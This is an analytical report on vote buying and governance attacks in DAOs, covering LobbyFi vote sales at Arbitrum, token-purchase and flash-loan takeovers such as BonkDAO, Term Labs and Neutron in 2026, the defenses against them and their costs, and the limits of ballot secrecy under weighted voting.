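In early 2025 a single holder delegated about 18 million ARB to LobbyFi, raising LobbyFi's share of the votes on a typical proposal from about 1% to 10%. Most Arbitrum proposals drew between 140 million and 200 million votes at the time. On yes-or-no questions more than 80% of votes usually went the same way, so a 10% bloc rarely decides such a vote. A bloc that size is more likely to decide an election, because candidates near the cutoff may be close together. In an example from Colebrander and Nave with eight candidates for five seats, a 10% bloc lifts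 a candidate with 0.16% of the votes from sixth place to fourth.

### The April 2025 committee election

The first expensive vote purchase came in an election for the committee that would oversee OpCo, an operating company Arbitrum was setting up to carry out its projects. Twelve candidates ran for three seats, and voting lasted from March 27 to April 3, 2025.

LobbyFi publicly explained its price. It valued the seat at roughly 66 ether, counting pay of $7,500 a month for a year (about 47 ether) and a bonus of 100,000 ARB (about 19 ether). It offered the whole bloc of votes for 5 ether, or through an auction starting at 0.5 ether. The 5 ether price was 7.6% of the seat's value, well above LobbyFi's usual 1%. LobbyFi considered the election safe to sell because the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, had already approved the candidates. The Foundation replied that it had checked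 identities, conflicts of interest and ties to competing networks, and had left voters to judge who would do the job well.

On the weekend of March 29, an account called hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the use of 19.3 million votes, backed by tokens worth about $6.5 million. In *DAO Discussion*, a forum post that opened the debate on vote sales, the Foundation reported that the buyer had chosen "option 8". The ballot listed candidates alphabetically by first name, and the eighth was Joseph Schiarizzi, a software developer who posts as CupOJoseph. Schiarizzi said that he had not asked for the votes. He also disclosed that the buyer had told him the votes were for him, and he thought that disclosing this had hurt his candidacy.

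A delegate found that a single wallet had supplied 18.9 million of LobbyFi's 19.2 million ARB, or 98%. Colebrander and Nave counted 122 wallets and put the largest one's share at over 92%. The largest wallet had received 39 million ARB in November 2023 and appeared to be selling 790,000 every 30 days. The delegate saw no unclaimed income for it on LobbyFi's website and asked whether its owner was being paid at all.

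Other delegates reacted while the election was still open. Votes stayed encrypted until the close, so nobody could see a running total, but the purchase was public. SEEDGov, a delegate organization, wrote in the forum thread on the election, Entropy's *OpCo*, that the purchase had made the voting strategic and that most delegates were concentrating their votes to lift particular candidates above 20 million. For the same reason, SEEDGov voted for only three candidates, giving half its votes to Pedro Breuer and a quarter each to A.J. Warner and Patrick McCorry.

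Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo* ballot gives the final count:

| Candidate | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry | 54.59 million | Won a seat |
| A.J. Warner | 50.21 million | Won a seat |
| Frisson | 40.74 million | Won a seat |
| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 million | Fourth, no seat |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 million | Fifth, no seat |

Without the purchase, Schiarizzi would have had about 7 million votes and finished sixth. The bought votes lifted him to fourth, but he was still 14.4 million short of a seat. Some news reports got this wrong, including blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), which said the purchase had helped him win a seat. OpCo's first monthly forum update (2025) listed McCorry, Warner and the post's author as the elected members, and a later proposal on the voting site Goverland named Frisson as the third. The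 committee later appointed Breuer as an additional member.

The counter-voting decided the result only if it widened the gap between Frisson and Schiarizzi by more than 14.4 million votes, and the published totals do not show whether it did. Several delegates gave Frisson large shares of their votes because of his experience at Arbitrum and did not mention LobbyFi. The 20 million target was also too low, because Schiarizzi had supporters of his own and would have finished ahead of a candidate with 22 million votes.

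### blockful's test of the Security Council election

blockful, a company that studies the security of DAOs, bought votes later in 2025 in an election for a more powerful body. Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 members, half of whom stand for election every six months. It can make emergency changes to the network if nine members agree, and it can veto a harmful proposal that has passed a vote. Voting ran from October 13 to November 3.

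Soon after the purchase, blockful described it in *Governance Security* as a stress test. LobbyFi had put votes in the Security Council election up for sale, and blockful thought delegates had overlooked the risk because nobody had yet acted on it. The company bought votes for its own candidacy and said it would give up the seat if it won, unless the DAO asked it to stay. It argued that the test was safe because an attacker would need four of the 12 seats to block an emergency change. According to a delegate's post, the votes cost 1.4 ether. The delegate understood that LobbyFi had opened the sale immediately before the purchase, and asked whether blockful had arranged it directly.

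Delegates who still had votes in reserve used them to push blockful out of the top six, and it did not win a seat. Voters couldn't change a vote once they had cast it, so only delegates who had held some back could respond. Votes cast in the election's first week counted in full, and later votes counted for progressively less, so delegates who waited past the first week gave up part of their voting weight.

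Entropy, a firm that helps run Arbitrum's governance, accused blockful of creating an emergency to show that Arbitrum needed its research, though it did not object to the existence of vote-buying services. It argued that people might have concluded that an attack on the network had succeeded if delegates had not stepped in. Another critic, who had worked on the Security Council's contracts, pointed out that a resignation would have left the council with 11 members or required a change to its list of signers, and that even small complications matter for a body that protects so much money.

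blockful answered that it had tried quieter methods months before. It had warned the Foundation about LobbyFi and the Security Council, applied to the DAO for a grant without success, and written to Entropy without getting a reply. Entropy claimed that blockful had promised to resign only under pressure, after it had fallen out of the top six. blockful replied that the promise was in the original post, published minutes after the purchase. It also compared buying votes with two practices that delegates tolerate, candidates voting for themselves and candidates offering favors for votes.

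Other delegates supported the experiment, and some wanted blockful to keep the seat if it won. The experiment showed that someone could rent a bloc of votes to support a candidate for Arbitrum's most sensitive body for a few thousand dollars. blockful estimated that guaranteeing a seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth about $8.5 million, so the votes it rented fell far short of guaranteeing a win.

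### The price of a vote

The table compares the recorded sales. Dollar figures use approximate prices at the time of each sale.

| Sale | Votes | Price paid | Value of the tokens | Price as a share of token value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several small sales before April 2025 | About 1 million each | Under $20 each | Over $300,000 each | Under 0.01% |
| A treasury committee's recommendation, March 2025 | 20.1 million | 0.0652 ether (about $120) | About $7 million | About 0.002% |
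| Committee election, April 2025 | 19.3 million | 5 ether (about $10,000) | About $6.5 million | About 0.15% |
| Security Council election, late 2025 | Not published | 1.4 ether (about $5,600) | $4 million to $5.5 million | Roughly 0.10% to 0.14% |

The Security Council figure depends on how many votes LobbyFi still had. If the bloc had not changed since April, the price was about 0.10% of token value. If its main holder had kept selling 790,000 ARB every 30 days, the bloc would have fallen to about 14.5 million votes by late October, and the price would have been nearer 0.14%.

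In March, a buyer paid $120 for more votes than $10,000 bought in the committee election. That was almost exactly the auction minimum, 10% of LobbyFi's fixed price of 0.65 ether, which suggests that nobody else made a serious bid. A shareholder who borrows stock for five days to vote it pays about 0.004% of its value, at the rate that Christoffersen and colleagues measured. The price of an ordinary vote was about equally close to zero at Arbitrum and at American companies.

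LobbyFi's list prices for proposals in March 2025 ranged from about 0.02% to 0.5% of token value, but few people paid them. If LobbyFi had sold its whole bloc at the fixed price on every eligible proposal in the first quarter of 2025, it would have earned 81 ether. Colebrander and Nave found from its contract that it actually sold 5.202 ether of votes. The committee election purchase apparently accounts for 5 of those, which leaves about $400 of fixed-price sales. Holders who delegated to LobbyFi earned a return of about 0.2% for the quarter.

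As the models predict, votes sold for a tiny fraction of the value of the tokens behind them. These prices do not show what a seller would demand for a harmful vote, because the LobbyFi team set most of them, partly by guessing what buyers would gain, and no seller had to weigh the harm from a particular proposal. The main holder's likely losses also suggest a low price. It held about 19 million of the 10 billion ARB created, or 0.19%, so a decision that reduced the value of all ARB by $5 million would have cost it about $10,000, even if its votes were certain to decide the result. The April buyer paid roughly the same amount.

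### The dispute over banning vote sales

The Arbitrum Foundation opened the debate after the committee election because it saw the purchase as a precedent and thought that silence would encourage more. Its main worry was legitimacy, because a committee no longer represents the active voters if someone wins a seat through votes a buyer paid for. It also worried that a vote-buying service, which earns more by attracting more voting power and selling it to the highest bidder, could eventually have enough to decide any proposal. The Foundation acknowledged that LobbyFi put idle votes to use and revealed when people bought them, but was "not convinced" that vote buying improves decisions. It preferred to discourage sales in the code of conduct and punish them where the evidence was indisputable, but left the choice to the DAO.

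It also explained how the DAO could disqualify bought votes. On Snapshot, which Arbitrum uses for most elections and for preliminary votes, someone could leave the bought votes out of the final tally. Proposals that spend money could send it first to a trusted group, which would return it if disqualification changed the result. Votes that carry out technical upgrades directly on the blockchain are harder to undo, because the Security Council would have to veto the upgrade during an eight-day delay.

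Most delegates who replied opposed a ban, and the most common reason was that it would drive sales out of sight. LobbyFi could use a new wallet, or a buyer could secretly hand a delegate $10,000. This argument is strong for determined buyers with good contacts, but it is weaker as a claim that a ban would change nothing, because a public website finds sellers, sets a price and lets any stranger buy 19 million votes in one transaction. A private buyer has to find sellers and agree on a price without that help. One delegate who opposed a ban conceded that hidden trading might be less efficient. Similarly, when the secret ballot took away an easy way to trade, buyers kept trying but paid less and often bought something different.

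Other delegates argued that holders should be allowed to rent out what they own. One asked why renting votes should be forbidden when people can already buy ARB in order to vote. Another considered LobbyFi better than lending services such as Aave, which alone had about 10 million ARB available to borrow. People who lend tokens through these services may not realize that borrowers can vote with them, whereas LobbyFi's sellers know what they are selling and receive the money. But the consent of buyer and seller is not enough to justify the sale, because a harmful vote also hurts every other holder, who did not agree to the sale.

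A third group argued that open sales let others react. Paulo Fonseca, a delegate, wrote that delegates could vote strategically in April only because the purchase was public. Lampros DAO, a delegate organization, made the same point in *DAO Discussion*, though it worried that openly selling seats could damage trust in Arbitrum. Both buyers lost their elections, which supports the argument to some extent, but neither was trying to surprise anyone. The April buyer acted several days before voting closed, and blockful announced its purchase within minutes. An attacker could wait until the last hour, when few delegates could respond.

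CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that LobbyFi defended itself in similar terms, pointing out that it discloses its proposals and prices and describing Arbitrum as a "7-party plutocracy". Colebrander and Nave's figures give that description some support, since the 16 largest delegates together had about 190 million votes, just over half of all delegated ARB.

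Colebrander and Nave also suggested that vote buying could sometimes correct a bad decision. In June 2023 the risk adviser Gauntlet urged Aave to freeze CRV, which meant no longer accepting it as collateral, because Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, had borrowed heavily against a very large holding. Aave's voters refused. In late July hackers stole more than $60 million from pools on Curve, the price of CRV fell, and Aave came close to a large loss before its voters approved the freeze in August. A public-spirited buyer might have bought enough votes to pass the proposal in June, but Egorov had much more to lose from a freeze than any such buyer had to gain, and could have outbid them.

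Delegates suggested several remedies short of a ban:

- **Pay holders to stay.** If Arbitrum paid a return on ARB that holders stake or assign to active delegates, fewer would use LobbyFi. Even a small return would compete with the 0.2% that sellers earned in a quarter. However, holders might collect both payments if the rules let them, as holders of locked CRV do.
- **Cap each voter's support for one candidate.** A delegate organization called WinVerse proposed a limit, for example 10 million votes. LobbyFi would have had to spread the rest among other candidates, but it could also divide its bloc among several wallets.
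- **Agree on prices.** The DAO could negotiate higher prices with LobbyFi for important votes. A competitor would have no reason to honor them, and higher prices might attract more holders to sell.

### What Arbitrum decided

Arbitrum loosened its rules in response. Under its earlier "responsible voting" policy, candidates could give themselves no more than a third of their own votes, and no more than they gave any other candidate. The April election showed that a candidate could easily avoid these limits by sending money to a new account and buying votes through it, which would put candidates who obeyed the policy at a disadvantage. Entropy proposed dropping the policy, and delegates approved the change in July 2025 with 158.98 million votes in favor, or 90.8%, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures*. Candidates could again cast all their votes for themselves,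 but were expected to disclose it. The new rules did not ban vote sales and applied as a trial until the end of January 2026.

Arbitrum's gaming investment fund, AGV, took no position on whether people should buy votes in its late 2025 council election, and bought votes stayed valid. But if a candidate won a seat only because of bought votes, the whole DAO would have to confirm the result in another vote. If the DAO refused, the seat would go to the next eligible candidate. Arbitrum DAO's *AGV* ballot, which ran from November 27 to December 4, repeated the rule.

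AGV's rule avoids judging why someone bought the votes. It also gives voters time to respond to a last-minute purchase, which openness alone does not. But it works only if officials know which votes someone bought, so it covers sales on a public platform but not private ones. The notice also did not exclude bought votes from the confirmation vote, though everyone would know about the original purchase by then.

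LobbyFi was still contentious in Arbitrum's elections in 2026, and none of these decisions had outlawed it. blockful stood again for the Security Council in March and described its earlier purchase as a test of Arbitrum's voting mechanisms. One delegate wrote in *March 2026 Security Council Election* (2026) that the LobbyFi controversy should not disqualify blockful. The final round ran from April 12 to May 3, and the sixth and last seat went to a candidate with 20.82 million weighted votes, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026). LobbyFi's entire bloc of early 2025, cast at full weight for one candidate, would have fallen about 1.5 million votes short of that total. A candidate with a modest following could have made up the difference, unless other delegates reacted as they had in 2025.

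### Secret deals and untried attacks

Public sales reveal little about private ones. Several Arbitrum delegates assumed that people already trade favors for votes in private chats, and blockful called this a known practice, but none of them documented a case. Colebrander and Nave found no confirmed bribes outside public platforms and no sign of a Dark DAO at Arbitrum. They also compared wallets' voting records across 69 proposals. Among wallets that had voted more than ten times, no two had identical records. At 90% similarity, the largest group held 7 million ARB, almost all of it in one wallet.

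That test can find accounts that one person controls over a long period. It would probably miss a bribe for a single vote, because selling one vote out of 69 would barely change a delegate's record. Delegates also have innocent reasons to agree with one another, so similar voting records are weak evidence of a deal. In an election, a private payment would look the same on the blockchain as an honest change of mind.

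The public record also contains no sale to a buyer trying to harm Arbitrum. LobbyFi would not knowingly have sold votes to such a buyer, so its prices come only from proposals it considered safe. Colebrander and Nave estimated that an attacker would need about 200 million ARB to overcome opposition and pass a harmful proposal, but public vote-selling and lending services together offered only about 75 million. The attacker would have had to get the other 125 million privately from delegates and large holders, at prices no open market has recorded.

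## Takeovers by buying tokens

An attacker who cannot rent enough votes can buy the tokens that carry them. Since 2022, attackers have repeatedly bought or borrowed enough governance tokens to pass proposals that gave them other people's money. No evidence has emerged that the attackers described here paid other holders for their votes. Their attacks are still relevant to the threat of bribery, because a winning vote is worth as much to someone who bribed voters as to someone who bought tokens. The attacks show how much an attacker can gain, how few votes are needed and how rarely other holders step in.

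Buying or borrowing tokens is more common than paying for votes. Of the 28 attacks and incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues had collected by 2024, 14 relied on control of tokens and 4 on paying for votes or voting power.

### How a takeover works

1. The attacker looks for a DAO that controls more money than it costs to win a vote. The ledger shows the treasury, the voting rules and past turnout.
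2. The attacker buys tokens and registers or stakes them so that they count.
3. The attacker submits a proposal that sends out the treasury or hands over control of the DAO's contracts, often under a harmless title.
4. The attacker votes, sometimes just before the close, when opponents have little time to respond.
5. The attacker triggers the passed proposal, moves the money, and sells the tokens.

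The rules allow every step of such a takeover, so the attacker doesn't have to break the code. In a DAO that requires registration, the attacker only needs more tokens than other holders have already registered. Feichtinger and colleagues compared the value of the registered tokens with that of the treasury at 26 DAOs in early 2024. They excluded each DAO's own tokens from its treasury because their price would probably collapse after a theft. At Ampleforth, the rest of the treasury was worth about five times as much as all the registered tokens.

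An attacker can also measure turnout directly by submitting test proposals. In 2023 someone bought more tokens of Synthetify, an inactive project on the Solana blockchain, than its three largest holders had. Over two months the buyer submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, and nobody else voted on any of them. The buyer then submitted another proposal with a hidden instruction to withdraw the project's funds, and it passed unopposed.

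### Flash loans and the snapshot block

A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction. Lenders therefore need no collateral, so someone with almost no money can control a large sum for a few seconds. Neodyme, a security firm, describes such loans as a low-risk way for lenders to earn interest.

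On April 17, 2022, an attacker used this method against Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get two-thirds of the votes, and passed a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine. An emergency function let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately, so the attacker could take Beanstalk's money and repay the loan in the same transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept about $76 million.

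The snapshot block prevents voting with flash-loaned tokens, because the borrower did not hold them when the DAO recorded balances. A delay of one block between proposal and snapshot is enough to defeat a flash loan, but Feichtinger and colleagues warned that it leaves other holders no time to register their tokens to vote against a hostile proposal. ENS, which runs Ethereum's naming system, had a one-block delay when they measured it. Some older contracts still have no protection. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* lists an attack on Unicly in the summer of 2026 in which someone borrowed the votes for a single block.

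Snapshots do not stop an attacker who buys tokens beforehand, and they let the attacker sell the tokens before the result, much as a shareholder can sell after the record date and still vote. In November 2023 someone bought tokens of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment project, proposed to seize its treasury, voted, and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K 'hostile governance attack' on DAO*, enough tokens for a quorum cost about $4,000, and the treasury held about $90,000. One of the founders appealed for votes, and holders narrowly defeated the proposal. Anyone could have canceled it after the sale left the attacker with too few tokens to sponsor a proposal, but nobody did.

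Six days later a second attacker bought enough tokens to outvote the defenders. The defenders had already proposed locking the treasury away forever, and the attacker's tokens did not count in that vote because it had begun before the purchase. Neither side wanted the money destroyed, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

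### The attacks of 2026

Blockaid, a security company, counted at least seven takeovers between June 9 and August 6, 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. BonkDAO, which controls the treasury of the Solana joke currency BONK, lost roughly nine-tenths of that. BONK had a market value of around $400 million at the time.

Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) traces that attack through the ledger. Proposals needed support from 1% of the token supply and took effect as soon as voting ended. On June 30 one account submitted a proposal to transfer the treasury. A second account acquired about 882.3 billion BONK, worth roughly $4.09 million and just over 1% of the supply, and voted yes. Other holders cast about 710 million votes against it, with tokens worth about $3,300. On July 6 the attacker moved 4.43 trillion BONK, worth about $20.5 million, and withdrew the tokens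 used to vote.

BonkDAO confirmed that it had lost about $20 million to attackers who had bought BONK beforehand. Outside analysts supplied the figure for the cost of the votes (Antipov, 2026, *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO*). BonkDAO also said it had identified the exchange wallets that bought the tokens and had given the information to the police. Buying tokens on an exchange that verifies its customers' identities can therefore expose an attacker in a way that using a private account does not.

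Blockaid adds that the attacker presented the proposal as a reward for people who voted yes. Such an offer resembles a bribe paid from the treasury. But the attacker cast almost all the yes votes, so the offer did not affect the result.

On July 15 another attacker locked up about $600 worth of tokens at BarnBridge, a financial service on Ethereum, and passed what looked like a routine upgrade. The upgrade gave the attacker control of a contract that users had authorized years earlier to move their money. The attacker used it to take about $777,000 from roughly 50 wallets, some of whose owners may have forgotten about BarnBridge.

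Term Labs, which runs lending vaults on Ethereum, had even fewer voters. Depositors could vote only if they converted their vault shares into a separate governance token, and hardly any had. Rekt's *Term Labs* reports that one deposit gave an attacker all the votes in five vaults and about 91% in a sixth. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) puts the cost at about $951, while Anmol's *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) puts it at roughly half an ether, or about $1,200. On August 23 the attacker, who had almost no money in the vaults, took about $8.5 million from the six, and the loss fell on depositors who had no votes. Term Labs confirmed the attack, closed the vaults to new deposits and revoked the governance roles.

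Three days earlier, *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) described a failed attempt. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, said its monitoring had found a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before the proposal could take effect. The DAO had set a low threshold for submitting proposals.

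The attack on Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos network, came in September. Neutron's developers had moved it to long-term maintenance in June, but it still hosted two financial applications, Astroport and Drop. *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (Antipov, 2026) describes a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover" that contained 11 commands to replace the administrators of those applications' contracts. About 11 minutes before the count, the attacker bought 31.62 million NTRN, Neutron's token, for $20,199 and staked them. Neutron evidently weighted votes by stake at the close of voting, since a snapshot taken at the start would have excluded tokens bought that late.

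The security company GoPlus estimated that all the staked NTRN was worth about $113,000, and it secured about $9.4 million. At the price the attacker paid, the new stake was around a sixth of the total, so it could win only because most other stakers did not oppose it.

According to Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, the attacker seized about $9.5 million but got only about a fifth of it out. Neutron stopped, trapping about $5 million. The validators of the Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, then halted their own chain for more than 24 hours to freeze another $2.2 million, which interrupted service for all its users. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, gives the attacker's final take as $1.8 million, about 90 times the cost of the votes.

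The evidence on Hifi Finance, a lending service, is thinner. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on a blockchain researcher called Spreek, who said in October that an attacker had won a last-minute ballot, created 25 million governance tokens and moved about $1 million of users' collateral. Spreek linked the vote to four transfers funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from. Hifi had been vulnerable since at least early 2024, when Feichtinger and colleagues found that holders voted with an average of only 1.98% of its tokens and that each of three accounts held more tokens than were registered to vote in total.

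| Attack in 2026 | Cost of the votes | Prize | Prize per dollar spent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO, July | About $4.1 million, mostly recoverable | $20.5 million | $5 | Attacker took it all |
| BarnBridge, July | About $600 | $777,000 | $1,300 | Attacker took it all |
| Term Labs, August | About $951 | $8.5 million | $8,900 | Attacker took it all |
| DAO protected by Binance, August | Not published | $1.2 million | Unknown | Stopped before it took effect |
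| Neutron, September | $20,199 | $9.5 million | $470 | Attacker kept about $1.8 million |
| Hifi Finance, October | Not published | About $1 million | Unknown | Attacker moved the collateral |

Most of these targets were small or neglected, so the ratios do not apply to large, active DAOs. At Uniswap, an attacker would need 40 million UNI for a quorum, worth about $240 million in late 2025, and would then face opposing votes and a two-day timelock. Uniswap's treasury also consists of UNI, which would lose value after a theft. BonkDAO is the important exception. Its token had a large market and active traders, but almost none of them voted.

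A winning vote in these DAOs moved the money automatically. The winner of a corrupt election takes office under laws that courts can enforce, and still has to steal the money afterward. A single stolen vote is therefore worth much more in DAOs like these, however the attacker gets it.

### When to buy and when to bribe

A buyer of tokens pays the full market price but can sell them afterward. The net cost is any loss on resale, including the effect of the buyer's own trades on the price, plus fees. A bribe costs less per vote up front, but the briber never gets it back.

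BonkDAO shows why the difference in cost may not matter. BONK fell about 7% after the theft, so the attacker would have lost about $290,000 by selling the voting tokens that evening. Bribing holders for the same number of votes could in theory have cost about $7,000, if they had asked for 2.5% of their expected loss, as in the example of the dispersed DAO. But the saving would have been only about 1.4% of the prize, and the attacker would have had to advertise the scheme to people who could still defeat it. People who sell tokens on an exchange, by contrast, receive the market price and never learn what the buyer intends.

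Buying tokens therefore suits takeovers of projects whose tokens have lost most of their value, because a controlling stake costs so little that a cheaper bribe is hardly worth arranging. In a thin market, however, a buyer pushes the price up. BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control* describes an attempt in March 2026 on Moonwell, a lending service, in which someone bought 40 million tokens and voted a proposal past its quorum. The buyer paid about $1,800 for tokens that would have cost $1,000 at the earlier price. That was still a trivial sum, but the same effect would make a large share of a valuable token ruinously expensive. Across the two largest decentralized exchanges on Ethereum, Feichtinger and colleagues found enough tokens for sale to match the average vote at only two DAOs. The true number could be higher, since they did not count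 ordinary exchanges.

Bribery becomes more attractive when the tokens are valuable. Colebrander and Nave's estimate of 200 million ARB for a harmful proposal at Arbitrum implies a purchase of about $57 million at late 2025 prices. If the attack halved the price, the buyer would lose about $28 million, while holders who asked for 2.5% of their loss would sell their votes for about $700,000, a theoretical minimum. Large delegates would presumably ask for more, because they are more likely to decide the result and have reputations to protect. Instead of bribing voters, an attacker could buy the tokens and hedge against the fall in price, though Feichtinger and colleagues note that the necessary derivatives may be hard to get for some tokens.

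Someone seeking votes can borrow tokens instead of buying them, so that the lender bears any fall in price, as with shares borrowed over a record date. But the borrower still has to post collateral, and others can see a large loan. In early 2022 someone allegedly borrowed governance tokens to sway a vote at the lending service MakerDAO, then returned them without voting after others noticed.

After the snapshot block, buying tokens no longer adds votes, so an attacker who is short of a majority can only persuade, deceive or pay people who already have votes. Snapshots ended flash-loan voting in most DAOs, but they do not prevent vote buying, and they give a late attacker a reason to try it. Bribery also works on tokens that their owners cannot sell, such as CRV locked for four years.

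### Defenses and what they cost

BonkDAO had no timelock, so nobody could step in after the vote. Term Labs had a seven-day delay and let depositors veto proposals, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), but apparently neither stopped the attack. Nobody opposed the proposal during the delay, and its first actions switched off a separate delay on dangerous transactions. A timelock works only if someone who can cancel the proposal is watching and the proposal cannot remove the protection.

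Long delays also slow honest decisions. Feichtinger and colleagues warned that this can be dangerous for a service that must respond quickly to the market, such as a lender whose collateral is losing value.

Monitoring has worked in some cases. Earlier in 2026 an attacker proposed replacing the contracts behind hyUSD, a dormant fund on the Reserve platform, which would have put about $80,000 and all the tokens staked on it at risk. The developers received an alert as soon as the proposal appeared and warned holders on Telegram. Within 24 hours, holders had staked enough tokens to outvote the attacker. This account comes from Hypernative, which sold the monitoring service, but the attacker's withdrawal is consistent with it. Projects without paid developers have nobody to receive such an alert. Feichtinger and colleagues found that the DAOs they studied relied on X, Telegram and Discord to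 reach holders, many of whom may have stopped reading those channels. Another approach is to reward people who report weaknesses. A proposal at ENS DAO did this for researchers who had disclosed a weakness in its governance in April 2024, with part of the reward in tokens released over two years.

Last-minute purchases need a different remedy. Lido, a staking service, adds a second phase to its votes in which holders can only vote no or change a yes to a no. This gives opponents time to respond to an attacker who appears in the final minutes of the first phase. A similar rule would have given Neutron's stakers that time, though few had taken part in the first place.

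A higher quorum makes an attack more expensive. If BonkDAO had required 5% of the supply instead of 1%, the attacker would have needed more than $20 million in tokens, about as much as the prize. The attacker would still have recovered most of that money by reselling the tokens, and a 7% price fall would have cost only about $1.4 million. Honest proposals would also have trouble reaching 5%. Average turnout in early 2024 was about 1.1% of supply at Optimism, 1.5% at ENS and 5% at Uniswap. Arbitrum commissioned research on the return an attacker could expect, including Castle Labs' *Exploring the Viability of Governance Attacks*, partly to decide whether to change its quorum.

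BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) blames Term's loss on thresholds that depended on how many people took part, with no minimum amount of money behind a decision. A threshold set at a fixed number of tokens becomes cheap to reach when the token's price collapses, as at Indexed Finance. A quorum is also a weaker barrier to a briber, who can reach it by paying people who would otherwise have ignored the proposal.

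A veto council, a small group that can cancel a proposal after it passes, protects against both token purchases and bribes because it can cancel a harmful proposal without knowing how the attacker won. Hifi had no such council in early 2024. A veto council can also block proposals it merely dislikes, and a careless design may give it access to the treasury. If token holders elect the council, as at Arbitrum, an attacker can try to buy seats first. After the two attacks on it, Indexed Finance gave control of its funds to former contributors who sign transactions jointly. This protected the money but ended token voting over it.

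DAOs can also limit what one vote can do. A rule that no proposal may spend more than 1% of the treasury would have reduced the BonkDAO theft to about $205,000. But DAOs also need to limit upgrades and the creation of new tokens. In June 2026 an attacker bought just over half of the 16,384 tokens of a project called Token of Power, used a single transaction to create 10 billion more, and sold them for about $1.59 million.

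Exit rights let dissenters leave with their share of the treasury before a hostile majority can spend it. Nouns DAO, an organization built around digital collectibles, lets a large enough minority split off into a new DAO. A large group did so, and each member could then withdraw a proportional share. Exits usually take time, so they help only against attacks that people anticipate. They also work much better for a treasury of ordinary tokens than for a lending service, because departing members can't divide a lending service's rules among themselves.

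Exit rights reduce what an attacker can gain from bribery, because the attacker can take only what is left after other holders exit. But a holder who expects to get out safely has less to lose from a bad result, and so may sell a vote for less.

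## Whether ballot secrecy stops bribery in weighted voting

Timelocks, quorums and veto councils limit what an attacker can do with a majority of the votes. Ballot secrecy would act earlier, by preventing a buyer from checking whether the people she paid voted as agreed. British buyers cut what they paid for a vote by about half once the ballot became secret, and DAOs could in principle adopt the same protection. But token holders cast votes of different sizes, and those sizes can reveal how they voted.

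### Secrecy that ends when voting does

Snapshot has offered a partial form of secrecy called shielded voting since 2022. Voters encrypt their ballots, and several operators each hold a piece of the decryption key. The ballots stay encrypted until the poll closes, and then everyone can read them. Bezzenberger and Luhn (2022), in *Shielded Voting Using Threshold Encryption*, presented shielded voting as a remedy for misbehavior and voter apathy. Shutter, the project behind the encryption, reports more than 370,000 votes in over 800 communities.

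Hiding the running total addresses two of the four problems described in PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, a survey by a privacy research team at the Ethereum Foundation, with Shutter among its authors. Voters can no longer drift toward whichever side is ahead, and a whale cannot wait until the last hour to see exactly how many votes it needs. The other two problems, social pressure and vote markets, remain because they depend on how individuals voted, which is still visible after the close. A buyer loses little by waiting until then, since a careful buyer on Snapshot would have withheld payment until the close anyway.

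Arbitrum's committee election of April 2025 used shielded voting, which kept votes secret for only a few days. Joseph Schiarizzi, the candidate who received the bought votes, wrote in *DAO Discussion* that neither he nor anyone else could verify that LobbyFi had cast them for him. He had only the buyer's word for it. But the Arbitrum Foundation opened that discussion only after the election ended, and its first post stated that all 19.3 million bought votes had gone to Schiarizzi.

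Secrecy may also have hampered the buyer's opponents. The delegates who voted strategically against Schiarizzi set their target too low, and they could not see how much support he had. PSE acknowledged that secrecy can hamper opponents, citing the 2024 fight at Compound, where members called on others to vote no while the poll was open. It argued that an attacker always knows more than the defenders, who cannot tell how many wallets the attacker controls, and that such cases are rare and do not outweigh the benefits of privacy.

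A permanent version would keep the ballots secret after the count. Shutter's *Permanent Shielded Voting is Coming to Snapshot* announced a system based on homomorphic encryption, which can add encrypted ballots together without decrypting them. The operators decrypt only the total, and zero-knowledge proofs let outsiders check it. brainbot (2025), the company that develops Shutter, released a prototype that October on a copy of Snapshot's interface. By July 2026, brainbot (2026) had submitted code to Snapshot for review and still listed a first test release among its goals. PSE rated the maturity of the temporary version as high and that of the permanent one as low.

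Permanent secrecy also requires lasting trust in the operators, because any group of them large enough to decrypt the total could decrypt a single ballot for a buyer. One of Shutter's production services had five operators in July 2026, and any three of them together could decrypt.

### What an exact total gives away

A vote buyer can learn a great deal about individual voters from weighted totals, but almost nothing about any one voter from an ordinary election that ends with 2,510 votes to 1,507. *B-Privacy*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Samuel Breckenridge, Dani Vilardell and colleagues, gives a toy example in which Alice has 1.2 votes and everyone else has exactly 1. If the totals are 1,507 yes and 2,510.2 no, Alice voted no, because nobody else could have contributed the 0.2.

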